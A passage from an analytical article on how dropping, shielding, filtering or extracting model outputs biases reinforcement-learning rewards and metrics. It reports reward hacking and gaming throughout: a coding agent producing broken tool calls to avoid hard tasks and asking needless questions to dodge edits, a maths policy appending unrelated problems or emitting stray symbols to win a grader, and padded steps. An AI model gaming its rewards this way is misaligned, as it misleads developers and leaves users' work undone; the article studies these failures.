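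With GRPO, by contrast, the push on z disappears if the program computes the group's statistics from the kept attempts alone, just as the push towards finishing did when training filtered out cut answers in this way. But live training normally has only one response to each user request, so Cursor probably could not form such groups from it.

The drift also requires the model to respond differently to hard and easy tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have 20%. If one logit controlled attempts on both, the average reward for an attempt would be 2 × 0.55 − 1 = +0.1, and training would favour attempts on all tasks. Broken calls can replace attempts on the hard half only because a large model's output can depend on signs of difficulty in the prompt.

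### What happens to the reported score

The same mix of tasks shows how discarding outputs can mislead the developers. The table assumes that the model attempts every easy task and that its success rates on attempted tasks stay the same.

| Hard tasks attempted | Examples kept | Accuracy on kept examples | Requests that get a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 55% | 55% |
| 50% | 75% | 67% | 50% |
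| 25% | 62.5% | 76% | 47.5% |
| 0% | 50% | 90% | 45% |

Accuracy on the kept examples rises by 35 points although the model is no better at anything, and users get right answers 10 points less often. The quickest warning is the falling share of kept examples in the second column, which would alert a team even if it didn't know why the calls were failing. Counting each broken call as a failure makes the third column identical to the fourth.

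Discarding an output is still justified when its tool call failed for a reason unrelated to the model, such as a server outage. The failure is no evidence about the model's output, so a penalty would punish whatever the model happened to write. A program that checks only whether the call ran can't distinguish these failures from ones the model caused.

### Failed calls in other agents

*VeriGraph* (2026), a paper on data-analysis agents, also excludes an attempt from the training update unless the agent submits an answer in time and at least one tool call succeeds. The stated purpose is to keep the model from imitating its own malformed attempts early in training. However, when a malformed attempt earns a below-average reward, training on it would make such attempts rarer, and excluding it gives up that correction.

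*Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops a wrong attempt if all its tool calls failed, but keeps it if at least one succeeded. It argues that reasoning built without any working tool is no different from hallucination and makes learning less stable. This rule has the same loophole as Composer's original one, because a wrong attempt avoids a negative advantage if all its calls fail.

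Malformed calls can also spread when training keeps them but doesn't penalise them directly. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) trains research agents to search the web. In early versions, the software answered a malformed call with an error message and let the model continue. This worked reasonably well for Qwen3-8B, but after about 40 training steps the smaller Qwen3-4B often began producing so many malformed calls that the run crashed. The team then ended an attempt at its first malformed call and treated it as a format violation.

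A penalty on the whole attempt may be too blunt for long tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* points out that one call to a missing tool, among hundreds of calls, barely affects the final reward. Cursor now corrects the model at the turn where such an error occurs. It inserts a hint there, such as a reminder of the available tools, and computes the model's token probabilities with the hint in place. Training then moves the probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that turn only.

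*The Cost of Failure* (2026) instead adds a separate score for the share of an attempt's tool calls that were valid. An attempt with no calls scores 0, so this score doesn't reward the model for avoiding errors by never using a tool. An attempt with 8 valid calls out of 10 scores 0.8. The model could inflate this score with pointless calls, since ten more valid ones would raise it to 0.9.

An agent can misuse its tools even when all its calls run. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes penalties for poor tool use, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. The team also watches for new behaviours during training and adds rewards to discourage them as needed. It found the model leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments and at times using only the terminal. Cursor chose not to exclude attempts that ran past the length limit, having seen no benefit from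 doing so at small scale.

### Experiments on dropping and penalising

Cursor changed its rule in a live product and published no comparison. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) reports a more controlled test on a different task. A language model turns a written description of a business process into a diagram by writing text that a program parses and translates into a standard diagram format. If parsing or translation fails, there is no diagram to score, and the reward is 0 or −1, depending on the experiment. For a valid diagram, the reward is the average of three scores between 0 and 1: syntactic (whether it follows the rules of the notation), pragmatic (whether it is simple enough to read) and semantic (whether it matches a reference diagram).

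A reward of 0 differs slightly from dropping the output. Valid diagrams earned around 0.8, so a 0 is far below the average and still makes invalid outputs rarer. The experiment therefore tests whether a harsher penalty has any further effect. These results are for two models that the team had first trained on example diagrams.

| Model | Reward for invalid output | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic | Valid outputs, of 105 |
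|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −1 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 |

The penalty made no significant difference for Llama. Without the penalty, Qwen converged on one simple template for every description, and its syntactic scores had a standard deviation of only 0.002.

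Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty preserved variety because different processes need different structures to be valid. That is hard to reconcile with the last column, where the template was valid for 104 of the 105 descriptions, slightly more than the varied diagrams were. The template didn't earn a higher reward either. Its three scores averaged 0.754, compared with 0.793 for the model trained with the penalty, and its average is still lower if invalid outputs count as 0. Training appears to have got stuck on a poor solution.

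Reward normalisation may be another explanation. The training samples four diagrams per prompt and computes their advantages as GRPO does. Suppose three valid diagrams score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fourth is invalid. If the invalid diagram gets a reward of 0, the best and worst valid diagrams get advantages of 0.85 and 0.28. If it gets −1, they get 0.70 and 0.45. The harsher penalty hardly changes the pressure against invalid output, since the invalid diagram's advantage only moves from −1.70 to −1.73, but it more than halves the gap between the best and worst valid diagrams' advantages. That might have slowed Qwen's shift towards the simplest diagrams. This is a guess, and it could apply only to groups that contain an invalid output.

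The result may not generalise. When the team skipped the training on examples, Qwen's syntactic score was again lower without the penalty (0.784 against 0.875), but Llama's was higher (0.850 against 0.664). Two Llama runs with mathematically identical rewards also had syntactic scores of 0.926 and 0.869, so a gap of 0.057 can arise by chance. Qwen's earlier gap of 0.138 is more than twice as large.

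The study's quality scores have the same problem as Cursor's kept examples, because they are averages over valid diagrams only. Here, this understates the improvement. Before reinforcement learning, Llama produced only 36 valid diagrams, with a syntactic score of 0.824. Training with the penalty raised the score to 0.926, but if invalid outputs count as 0, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.90. The team prints the number of valid outputs next to each score for this reason.

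In a second experiment, reported in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that stronger penalties on outputs a monitor flagged as reward hacking suppressed the hacking more but carried a risk, and that dropping the flagged outputs was sometimes preferable. This doesn't contradict Cursor's repair, because the test for a broken tool call is close to exact, while a monitor has to judge whether an output is a hack and will sometimes be wrong. Penalising a good output that was flagged by mistake makes the model less likely to produce it, while dropping it only wastes the sample.

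### Clarifying questions in place of edits

Composer's second unwanted behaviour was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written. This was harder to repair because users sometimes need the model to ask. Jackson and colleagues want it to do so when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but the post does not specify the change.

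The first repair would not work here. Under the earlier formula, scoring every question as −1 would make the model edit even when it had almost no idea what the user wanted. Scoring it at −0.5 would allow questions when the chance of a successful edit is below 25%, but that rule ignores whether an answer would help. For example, the chance of correctly fixing a hard bug may stay at 20% however many questions the model asks.

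One possible solution is to credit the question with what happens afterwards. Suppose an answer would raise the chance of success from p to p′, and the interruption costs the user c. Asking is then worthwhile if

(2p′ − 1) − c > 2p − 1, or p′ − p > c/2.

With c at 0.2, a question is worth asking only if the answer raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. A rise from 40% to 80% is enough, but one from 80% to 85% is not. For the model to learn this, training would need to include the conversation after the question, and some users will leave without answering.

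This behaviour matters when interpreting the live results that Cursor reports for Composer 1.5. In a controlled comparison, edits persisted in the code 2.28% more, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. If edit persistence is measured as a share of the edits made, a model could raise it just by avoiding risky edits. Counting dissatisfied follow-ups is a partial check, since a user annoyed by a needless question can complain.

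### Completions that developers accept

Code completion tools suggest text while a developer types. The developer presses tab to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. The usual metric is the *accept rate*, which *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) defines as accepted completions divided by shown completions. The paper also cites earlier evidence that this rate correlates strongly with how productive developers feel.

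GitHub originally optimised its Copilot completions for acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It moved to a wider set of metrics, including *accepted-and-retained characters*, which counts text that the developer accepts and leaves in place.

Acceptance rate and retained characters can rank suggestions differently. Suppose developers accept a closing bracket 90% of the time and a 200-character function 30% of the time, and keep half of the function's text when they accept it. The bracket's acceptance rate is three times as high, but the function adds an average of 30 retained characters each time it is shown (0.3 × 200 × 0.5), while the bracket adds less than one.

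Counting retained characters can encourage longer output, and an early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning did favour longer completions with too many comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking and added guardrails that penalise unnecessary commentary. The retained-character metric may not have caused the problem, because GitHub describes its training rewards in terms of quality, relevance and helpfulness and does not say that this metric was one of them. GitHub reports that the new model's suggestions had 20% more accepted-and-retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate.

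### When no suggestion is the right output

Cursor's completion model, Tab, runs whenever a developer types or moves the cursor, which amounts to over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it to decide when to suggest something. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

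0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive exactly when p is above 25%, so the best policy is to show a suggestion only above that threshold. The threshold reflects a judgement that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

Mathematically, silence in Tab is the same as a dropped broken call in Composer. Both receive zero reward, and training makes them more likely when the alternative has a negative average reward. But a broken call leaves a Composer user's requested work undone, whereas a developer who is typing has asked for nothing, loses nothing when no suggestion appears, and may lose concentration when a bad one does. Sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the developer will type next, so penalising silence would only add unhelpful suggestions.

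This reward is also better than the accept rate. If a suggestion has a 90% chance of acceptance at one moment and another has a 40% chance at a second moment, showing only the first gives a higher accept rate than showing both (90% compared with 65%), but a lower reward (0.65 compared with 0.80). Maximising the accept rate would make the model discard useful suggestions, just as Composer discarded hard tasks.

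Cursor reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. GitHub has published similar figures for three 2025 releases of next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes changes to existing code. If these are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, multiplying the two as ratios (0.79 × 1.28 for Cursor) gives the change in accepted suggestions.

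| Release | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Accepted suggestions, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

With Tab and GitHub's May release, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer that they did not want. That is a real improvement, but a smaller one than a 28% higher accept rate suggests. In November, GitHub's users apparently missed a few suggestions they would have accepted, but were shown fewer suggestions overall. Whether that is better depends on the developer, since some users complained to GitHub that the feature made suggestions too often and others that it did not make them often enough.

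The accept rate also doesn't measure what happens after a user accepts a suggestion. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), participants on average accepted 18.4 suggestions and modified accepted text 17.7 times, though both numbers varied greatly between people. The study also measured how often participants accepted incorrect suggestions, which the accept rate counts as successes.

These metrics also don't count suggestions that would have helped but were never shown. GitHub's first model for next edits, trained on finished code changes, often suggested nothing and performed worse than a general-purpose language model. Live training corrects this slowly, because the model learns about acceptance only from the suggestions it shows. If the model shows a suggestion with probability s, and developers would accept it with probability p, the push towards showing it is s(1 − s)(p − 0.25). When p is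 60%, that push is about 25 times weaker at s = 1% than at s = 50%.

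## Agents whose unsafe actions are replaced before scoring

Some errors would wreck a robot that learns by trial and error, so engineers often put a program between the learning agent and the world. The program, called a *shield* or *safety filter*, checks each action the agent chooses and, if the action is unsafe, carries out a safe one instead. The chosen action is the raw output, the executed action is the processed output, and the reward depends on the executed action. A length limit or a dropped example only removes something, but a shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, and the agent may get credit for the replacement.

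*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds a shield from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm treats the two as a game against the worst possible environment and finds the states from which the agent can always stay safe. The shield then allows every action that keeps the agent in those states. In one example, a 100-litre water tank fills at up to 2 litres a second, and its valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because the tank could gain another 6 before the valve closes.

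Some shields give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Others let it choose freely and replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer (2026) warn in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that it can bias the learning signal.

### Two rules for a replaced action

When a safe action replaces an unsafe one, the safe action gets its own reward as usual. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two rules for the unsafe action, which the agent chose but didn't carry out. Training can give it either a negative reward or the reward that the safe action earned.

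Suppose a robot at the top of a staircase can turn or drive forward. Turning earns a reward of +1, and driving forward would destroy the robot, for a reward of −100. The shield makes the robot turn whenever it chooses to drive forward.

| | Reward for choosing to turn | Reward for choosing to drive forward |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | +1 | −100 |
| Shield, unsafe choice punished | +1 | −1 |
| Shield, unsafe choice credited | +1 | +1 |

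Let u be the probability that the agent chooses to drive forward. As with Composer's broken calls, the push on this choice is u(1 − u) times the difference between the two rewards. If training credits the reward to the unsafe choice, both the difference and the push are zero. An agent that chooses to drive forward half the time then gets the maximum reward, and training does not push it to change. Without the shield, its average reward would be 1 − 101u, or −49.5.

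Punishment always pushes the robot towards turning, but the push, −2u(1 − u), weakens as the mistake becomes rare. It is −0.5 when u is 50% and about −0.02 when u is 1%. Even at 1%, the remaining mistakes would cancel everything the robot earned if the shield were removed, leaving an average reward of −0.01. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that punishment can't guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions, and they keep the shield on after training under both rules.

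Crediting can also make unsafe choices more common. If the agent has a third action, waiting, which is safe and earns 0, and it chooses each action a third of the time, the average reward is 2/3. Driving forward then has an advantage of +1/3, so training makes it more likely at the expense of waiting.

Replacing the shield with a different one can also lower the agent's score. If the new shield stops the robot instead of turning it, and stopping earns 0, the average score of the agent that drives forward half the time drops from 1 to 0.5. Nothing unsafe happens, but the agent had come to rely on the old shield turning the robot.

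If the same shield stays on, none of this matters, and crediting the unsafe choice is reasonable because the robot turns either way. Punishment may even lead the agent to learn a worse policy. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent could rank three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. Only the version with three ranked actions and no punishment found the optimal path, while the other shielded versions settled on a worse one.

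### When many unsafe actions become the same safe one

Motor commands are numbers, so a safety filter usually replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe value. If the highest safe speed is 1, commands of 1.5 and 3 both become 1. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). Many agents have a critic, a component that estimates how much reward an action will lead to. An accurate critic gives 1.5 and 3 the same estimate, so it provides no gradient back towards the safe range.

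Aliasing can lower performance even with the filter on. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with one state of a drone-balancing task. The learned action never entered the safe range, and even after the filter corrected it, it would not have been the best safe action.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the chosen and executed actions. With a limit of 1 and a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.025 for a command of 1.5 and 0.4 for a command of 3, so the gradient points towards the limit again. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found that this form of penalty worked best in their drone experiments. They acknowledge that an agent trained behind a filter may grow dependent on it, but they don't consider this a problem if the filter stays on.

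Some algorithms can instead learn from the executed action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic do this rather than learn only from the unsafe proposal. This avoids crediting an unsafe action with the result of the action that replaced it. But if training records only executed actions, the agent gets no data on unsafe ones and has to guess their value from other actions.

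### Experiments with the shield off

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested agents' dependence on a shield in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. At each crossing, the shield estimated the risk of a collision in each corridor and blocked the risky ones. Although the shield did not replace the agent's choice, the agent never experienced the results of a blocked one. In two of the four training set-ups, the agent also received −100 for every blocked action, which resembles the punishment rule.

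The table gives results for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off the other snake. Each policy played 1,000 games with the shield off and 1,000 with a strict shield on.

| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, −100 per blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, −100 per blocked action | 741 | 925 |

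With the shield off, the agent trained without a shield won at least 94 more games than any other. The standard deviation of the difference from chance in the games alone would be about 17, so the gap is clear, although a second training run might have produced somewhat different policies. With the shield on, all four policies performed about equally well. A more cautious agent showed the same general pattern.

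The penalty recovered less than half of the loss. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the danger was harder to learn from the penalty than from a collision, because the penalty fell on actions that might cause a collision later. The penalty was also the same size for a small risk as for a near-certain crash. Another possible reason is that the shield kept the agent out of dangerous positions during training, so the agent had little practice at escaping them.

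*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports a more encouraging result. The agents moved through six grid worlds they could only partly observe, and a shield restricted them to safe actions. In two conditions, the team removed the shield after 1,000 of the 5,000 training episodes, either all at once or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it to zero. An episode could contain at most one safety violation.

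| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The middle column makes sudden removal look better than it was, because all its violations came in the last 4,000 episodes. That is a rate of 47%, compared with 63% for agents that never had a shield. Fading the shield out worked far better. It exposed the agents to a few penalties for unsafe actions while the shield still caught most of them. The count during training is low partly because the shield was still on for some of that time, but there were only 5 violations afterwards, which suggests that the agents had learned to avoid unsafe actions themselves.

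Carr and colleagues' agents were safer than agents that had never had a shield, even when the shield was removed suddenly. This is the opposite of the Snake result. The main reason for the difference is probably that Carr and colleagues' agents kept training after the shield was removed and could learn from their mistakes, while the Snake policies had no further training. The grid worlds also gave rewards so rarely that agents without a shield often failed to learn the task at all, but the unshielded Snake agent learned to play well.

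### Evidence for training with the shield on

In Alshiekh and colleagues' driving simulation, the shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, shielding made no difference to the score but prevented every violation of the safety rules. Pranger and Könighofer report that an unshielded agent crossing slippery ground learned to reach its goal reasonably well but kept sliding into lava throughout training, while a shielded agent slid into it only a few times.

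*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training behind a perfect filter need not reduce final performance. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. An agent acting through it can therefore produce every safe behaviour and no unsafe ones, and each safe behaviour earns the same reward as it would without the filter, so the best agent in the filtered environment performs as well as the best safe agent. The theorem requires the same filter in use as in training. The robot that chooses to drive forward half the time is optimal by this theorem, because it always turns when the filter is on.

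Oh and colleagues also tested filters on a simulated car. A filter that simulated the consequences of each action allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the agents' final rewards matched or exceeded those of agents trained without a filter. A less reliable filter, based on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

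An agent can perform worse if its shield is added only after training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a cruise-control task, where a car must follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The agent trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for the agent that got it only afterwards. Tuning how the late shield chose among safe actions reduced the cost only to 10,768. The agent trained without the shield had learned a strategy that relied on actions the shield then blocked, and the shield intervened 13.5 times on average.

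In Snake, by contrast, training with the shield gave no clear advantage when the shield was on. The agent trained without the shield gained 100 points for a win and lost 100 for a defeat, so it had already learned to avoid most collisions. The cruise-control agent in this comparison trained with a penalty of only 10 per violation, which is small next to costs in the thousands. Adding a shield only after training probably does the most harm when the agent's own strategy is unsafe.

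### Language models behind an output filter

A company might train a language model on its output after a filter has blocked or rewritten anything unsafe. If the filter rewrites text, the second update rule applies directly, because an unsafe draft gets the reward of its safe version.

Suppose the reference model gives a good, safe answer 45% of the time, a good answer with an unsafe passage 5% of the time, and a useless answer the other 50% of the time. The filter deletes the unsafe passage before scoring, so both kinds of good answer score 1, and useless answers score 0. With a KL penalty at β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives good answers 88% of the time. The ratio of safe to unsafe good answers stays at 9 to 1, so unsafe answers rise from 5% to 8.8% of the raw output. Users would see the unsafe passages only if someone removed the filter.

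The effect of blocking on training depends on how the replacement message scores. If a safety metric gives full marks to a standard refusal of a harmful request, writing harmful text that the filter replaces with that refusal scores as well as refusing. If the replacement message scores badly, training makes blocked text rarer, but it may also favour harmful text that the filter misses.

The guarantee for perfect filters may not hold for text. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers content policies for which no program can always decide whether an output is forbidden. Under its assumptions, a filter that stops every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Such a filter isn't perfect in Oh and colleagues' sense, so their proof doesn't apply. Few safety policies are simple enough to avoid this problem, as a fixed list of banned words does.

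No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model behind an output filter and then measured its unsafe outputs with the filter off. Wong and colleagues penalised or dropped flagged outputs, so their model was never rewarded for a replacement text. Google ran all the safety tests in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) with filters off and found minimal policy violations. The report compares Gemma 4 with earlier Gemma models, not with a copy trained behind an output filter, so its results can't show whether such training makes a model depend on the filter.

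The shielding experiments are only a rough guide to what would happen with a language model. Their agents started with no knowledge of the task, while a language model has usually had some safety training before reinforcement learning begins, and a KL penalty would help preserve it. The model might therefore depend on its filter less than the Snake agents depended on their shield, unless the KL penalty is very small or absent. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the filter and one without, and count each copy's unsafe outputs with the filter on, with it off, and with a different filter in its place.

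## Maths answers extracted and normalised before checking

A program that grades maths solutions finds the final answer in each solution, rewrites it in a standard form (*normalises* it) and compares it with a stored reference answer. Finding and normalising make up the processing step g, and the comparison is the metric m. An error in any of them can change the reward. When the program misreads an answer, it still returns an ordinary 0 or 1, so developers may not notice for a whole training run.

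### One solution, step by step

Suppose a problem asks for the probability of rolling an even number with a fair die, and the stored answer is 0.5. The model lists the outcomes and ends with a box containing `\frac{1}{2}`, which is how the typesetting language LaTeX writes ½.

Depending on its design, the program takes the final answer from a box, from between a pair of tags, or from the last number in the text. Here it takes `\frac{1}{2}` from the box. Normalisation removes spaces, dollar signs and similar marks and turns the fraction into 1/2. The reward is then 0 if the program compares strings, because "1/2" and "0.5" differ, and 1 if it evaluates both as numbers.

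Suppose the model omits the box and ends with "so the probability is 1/2, and in 60 rolls we expect about 30 even numbers". A strict program finds no box and returns 0. A program that falls back on the last number compares 30 with 0.5 and also returns 0. The fallback can also reward mistakes, because a solution that ends "so the probability is 1/3, not 0.5" would earn a 1.

Verma (2026) warns in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that the fallback looks better than a strict rule because it finds a number in nearly every output, though often an intermediate one. In one of Verma's evaluations on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a token limit cut off a trained model's reasoning before it reached the boxed answer. The fallback took a number from the working, which made the model look broken. With a higher limit and a rule that accepted only boxed answers, the trained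 model scored 90.5% and the model it started from scored 89.5%. Chance could easily produce that difference on 200 problems.

### Right answers that fixed checkers reject

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each solution right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. *Precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right, was at least 0.99 in every test on mathematics. The table gives *recall*, the share of right answers that the checker accepts, on four sets of maths problems.

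| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Math-Verify (Hugging Face) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The verl checker mostly compares strings, while the other two can interpret LaTeX. Correct answers that were rejected included 45° where the reference was π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference was written as "n choose 4" in symbols. Recall was lower on solutions from stronger models, probably because these models solve harder problems with more complicated answers. On a set of general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

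Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided the need for labels by rewriting 4,990 stored answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as by adding a full stop. Every rejection was therefore certainly a false negative. About 2,000 of the answers were synthetic, added because some answer types are rare in real datasets.

| Configuration | Rewrites accepted | Accepted without synthetic answers |
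|---|---|---|
| String normaliser derived from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| String, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 57.5% |

Each score covers only the kinds of rewrite that the configuration is meant to handle, although the paper describes the inputs as identical. For instance, the string normaliser rejects every unreduced fraction, but its 95.2% score excludes those rejections. Still, the two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a paper that reports only "Math-Verify", without the setting, omits important information.

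Most of the rejections had little to do with mathematics. Both Math-Verify settings accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a full stop followed. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default setting's failures, and a few lines of code could fix most of them. Models don't produce all these rewrites equally often, which may be why Huang and colleagues measured a higher recall for Math-Verify on real solutions.

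The string normaliser accepted none of the answers that were still inside their box, because it is designed to run after another program has removed the box. A developer who left out that program would give every right answer a 0. The configuration with three kinds of comparison never rejected an equivalent rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them because it crashed or failed to parse them. A missing verdict becomes a false negative if training scores it as 0, and dropping the answer instead recreates the loophole behind Composer's broken tool calls.

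### How rejections teach a format

For example, a GRPO group of 16 answers to the die problem might have four correct answers written as 0.5, four correct answers written as ½, and eight wrong answers. A checker that compares strings accepts only the decimals, so the average reward is 0.25. The decimal answers get an advantage of +1.73, while the fractions get −0.58, the same as the wrong answers, so training pushes the model towards decimals.

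This requires the model to predict which form the reference takes. If the references mix decimals and fractions without a pattern, neither form gets more reward on average, and the rejections only add noise.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a checker rejects right answers because of their format. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an exact checker with known errors added. One version rejected right answers if the output contained `\[`, the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula and the most common format in normal training. Qwen3-1.7B learned to avoid the marker and reached 85.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under the exact checker.

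A more extreme version rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive English words, which misled the language detector. Both models improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

Working written in Chinese would do no harm in the homework checker, but it would be useless to English-speaking students on the tutoring site. Boxed answers, however, may be necessary for the product. If the homework checker extracts the number with the same program used in training, an unboxed answer never reaches the user, so a reward of 0 is correct even when the mathematics is right.

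### Gains that come from format alone

Since fixed checkers rarely accept wrong answers,

measured accuracy ≈ true accuracy × recall.

A model that solves 70% of problems scores about 62% if recall is 0.88. If training only teaches it to write answers in an accepted form, its score rises to 70% although it solves no more problems than before. With a recall of 0.78, the rise is about 15 points. A base model that often omits the box could gain more.

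In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite the Tülu 3 paper for the finding that extraction alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. They recommend that researchers also train a comparison model with a reward for format alone. Its gain shows roughly how much of the main result comes from format. Another test is to rescore the original, untrained model with a more tolerant checker. If its accuracy rises sharply, the original checker was missing right answers from the start.

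Some developers reward format separately, with a small reward for using the box and a larger one for the right answer. Verma describes how this can fail when a model can't yet solve the problems: the format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero.

Suppose the reward adds 0.8 for a right answer and 0.2 for a box. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong but 4 have a box, those 4 get an advantage of +1.73. Verma fixes this by multiplying the two parts instead of adding them, so that a box counts only when the answer is right. All 16 answers then get a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. But a model that never uses the box gets no help in learning to, so it has to learn the format from worked examples before reinforcement learning starts.

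### Unrelated problems and stray symbols that earned full marks

In the examples so far, the checker compared the model's answer with a known correct one. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a scorer that had no reference answers. The scorer was a language model that read the problem and the whole response, judged each step and gave a final verdict of yes or no, which became the reward.

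At first, the team set no rules for the response format. With two versions of the scorer, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. A third version, which judged only the final answer, seemed to work until about step 400, then failed in the same way.

The policy had learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one response, it had to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The right answer was 204, but the policy answered 2.5, the walker's speed from an earlier step. It then wrote a new problem, multiplying a small matrix by −½, and solved it correctly. The scorer graded the added problem instead of the original and gave a reward of 1.0.

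The team fixed this by giving a response 0 unless it had exactly one answer tag and one box, with nothing after the answer. Processing usually causes trouble when g removes too much, but here g removed nothing, and the fix made it stricter. With the format rule, the best scorer produced a model that averaged 47.4% on six sets of competition problems, compared with 43.9% for a model trained with reference answers and 34.5% for the starting model.

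A program that compares one extracted answer with a stored 204 would have rejected the matrix. But if the program accepted a match with any box in the response, a policy could exploit this by boxing every plausible number. Requiring exactly one box with nothing after it is therefore useful for fixed checkers too.

The rule did not prevent other exploits. When Rahman and colleagues added a reward for the share of steps that the scorer judged correct, the policy padded its solutions with trivial steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 during training. When they instead divided the step reward by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into a single step.

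A language model that checks answers can still misjudge them when it has access to the right answer. Huang and colleagues used a two-stage checker in which a fixed program judged each answer first and a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged only the answers that the program rejected. Fine-tuning the model on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts raised its average recall on the rejected answers from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

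The fine-tuned checker was nevertheless worse for training. Throughout the run, the team had GPT-4o rescore the policy's answers. The two scores agreed until about step 450, when the training reward surged. GPT-4o's score later fell steeply. The policy was answering with a single symbol such as "{" or with long gibberish, and the checker accepted these answers. This gap between the scores did not appear when the original model was the checker.

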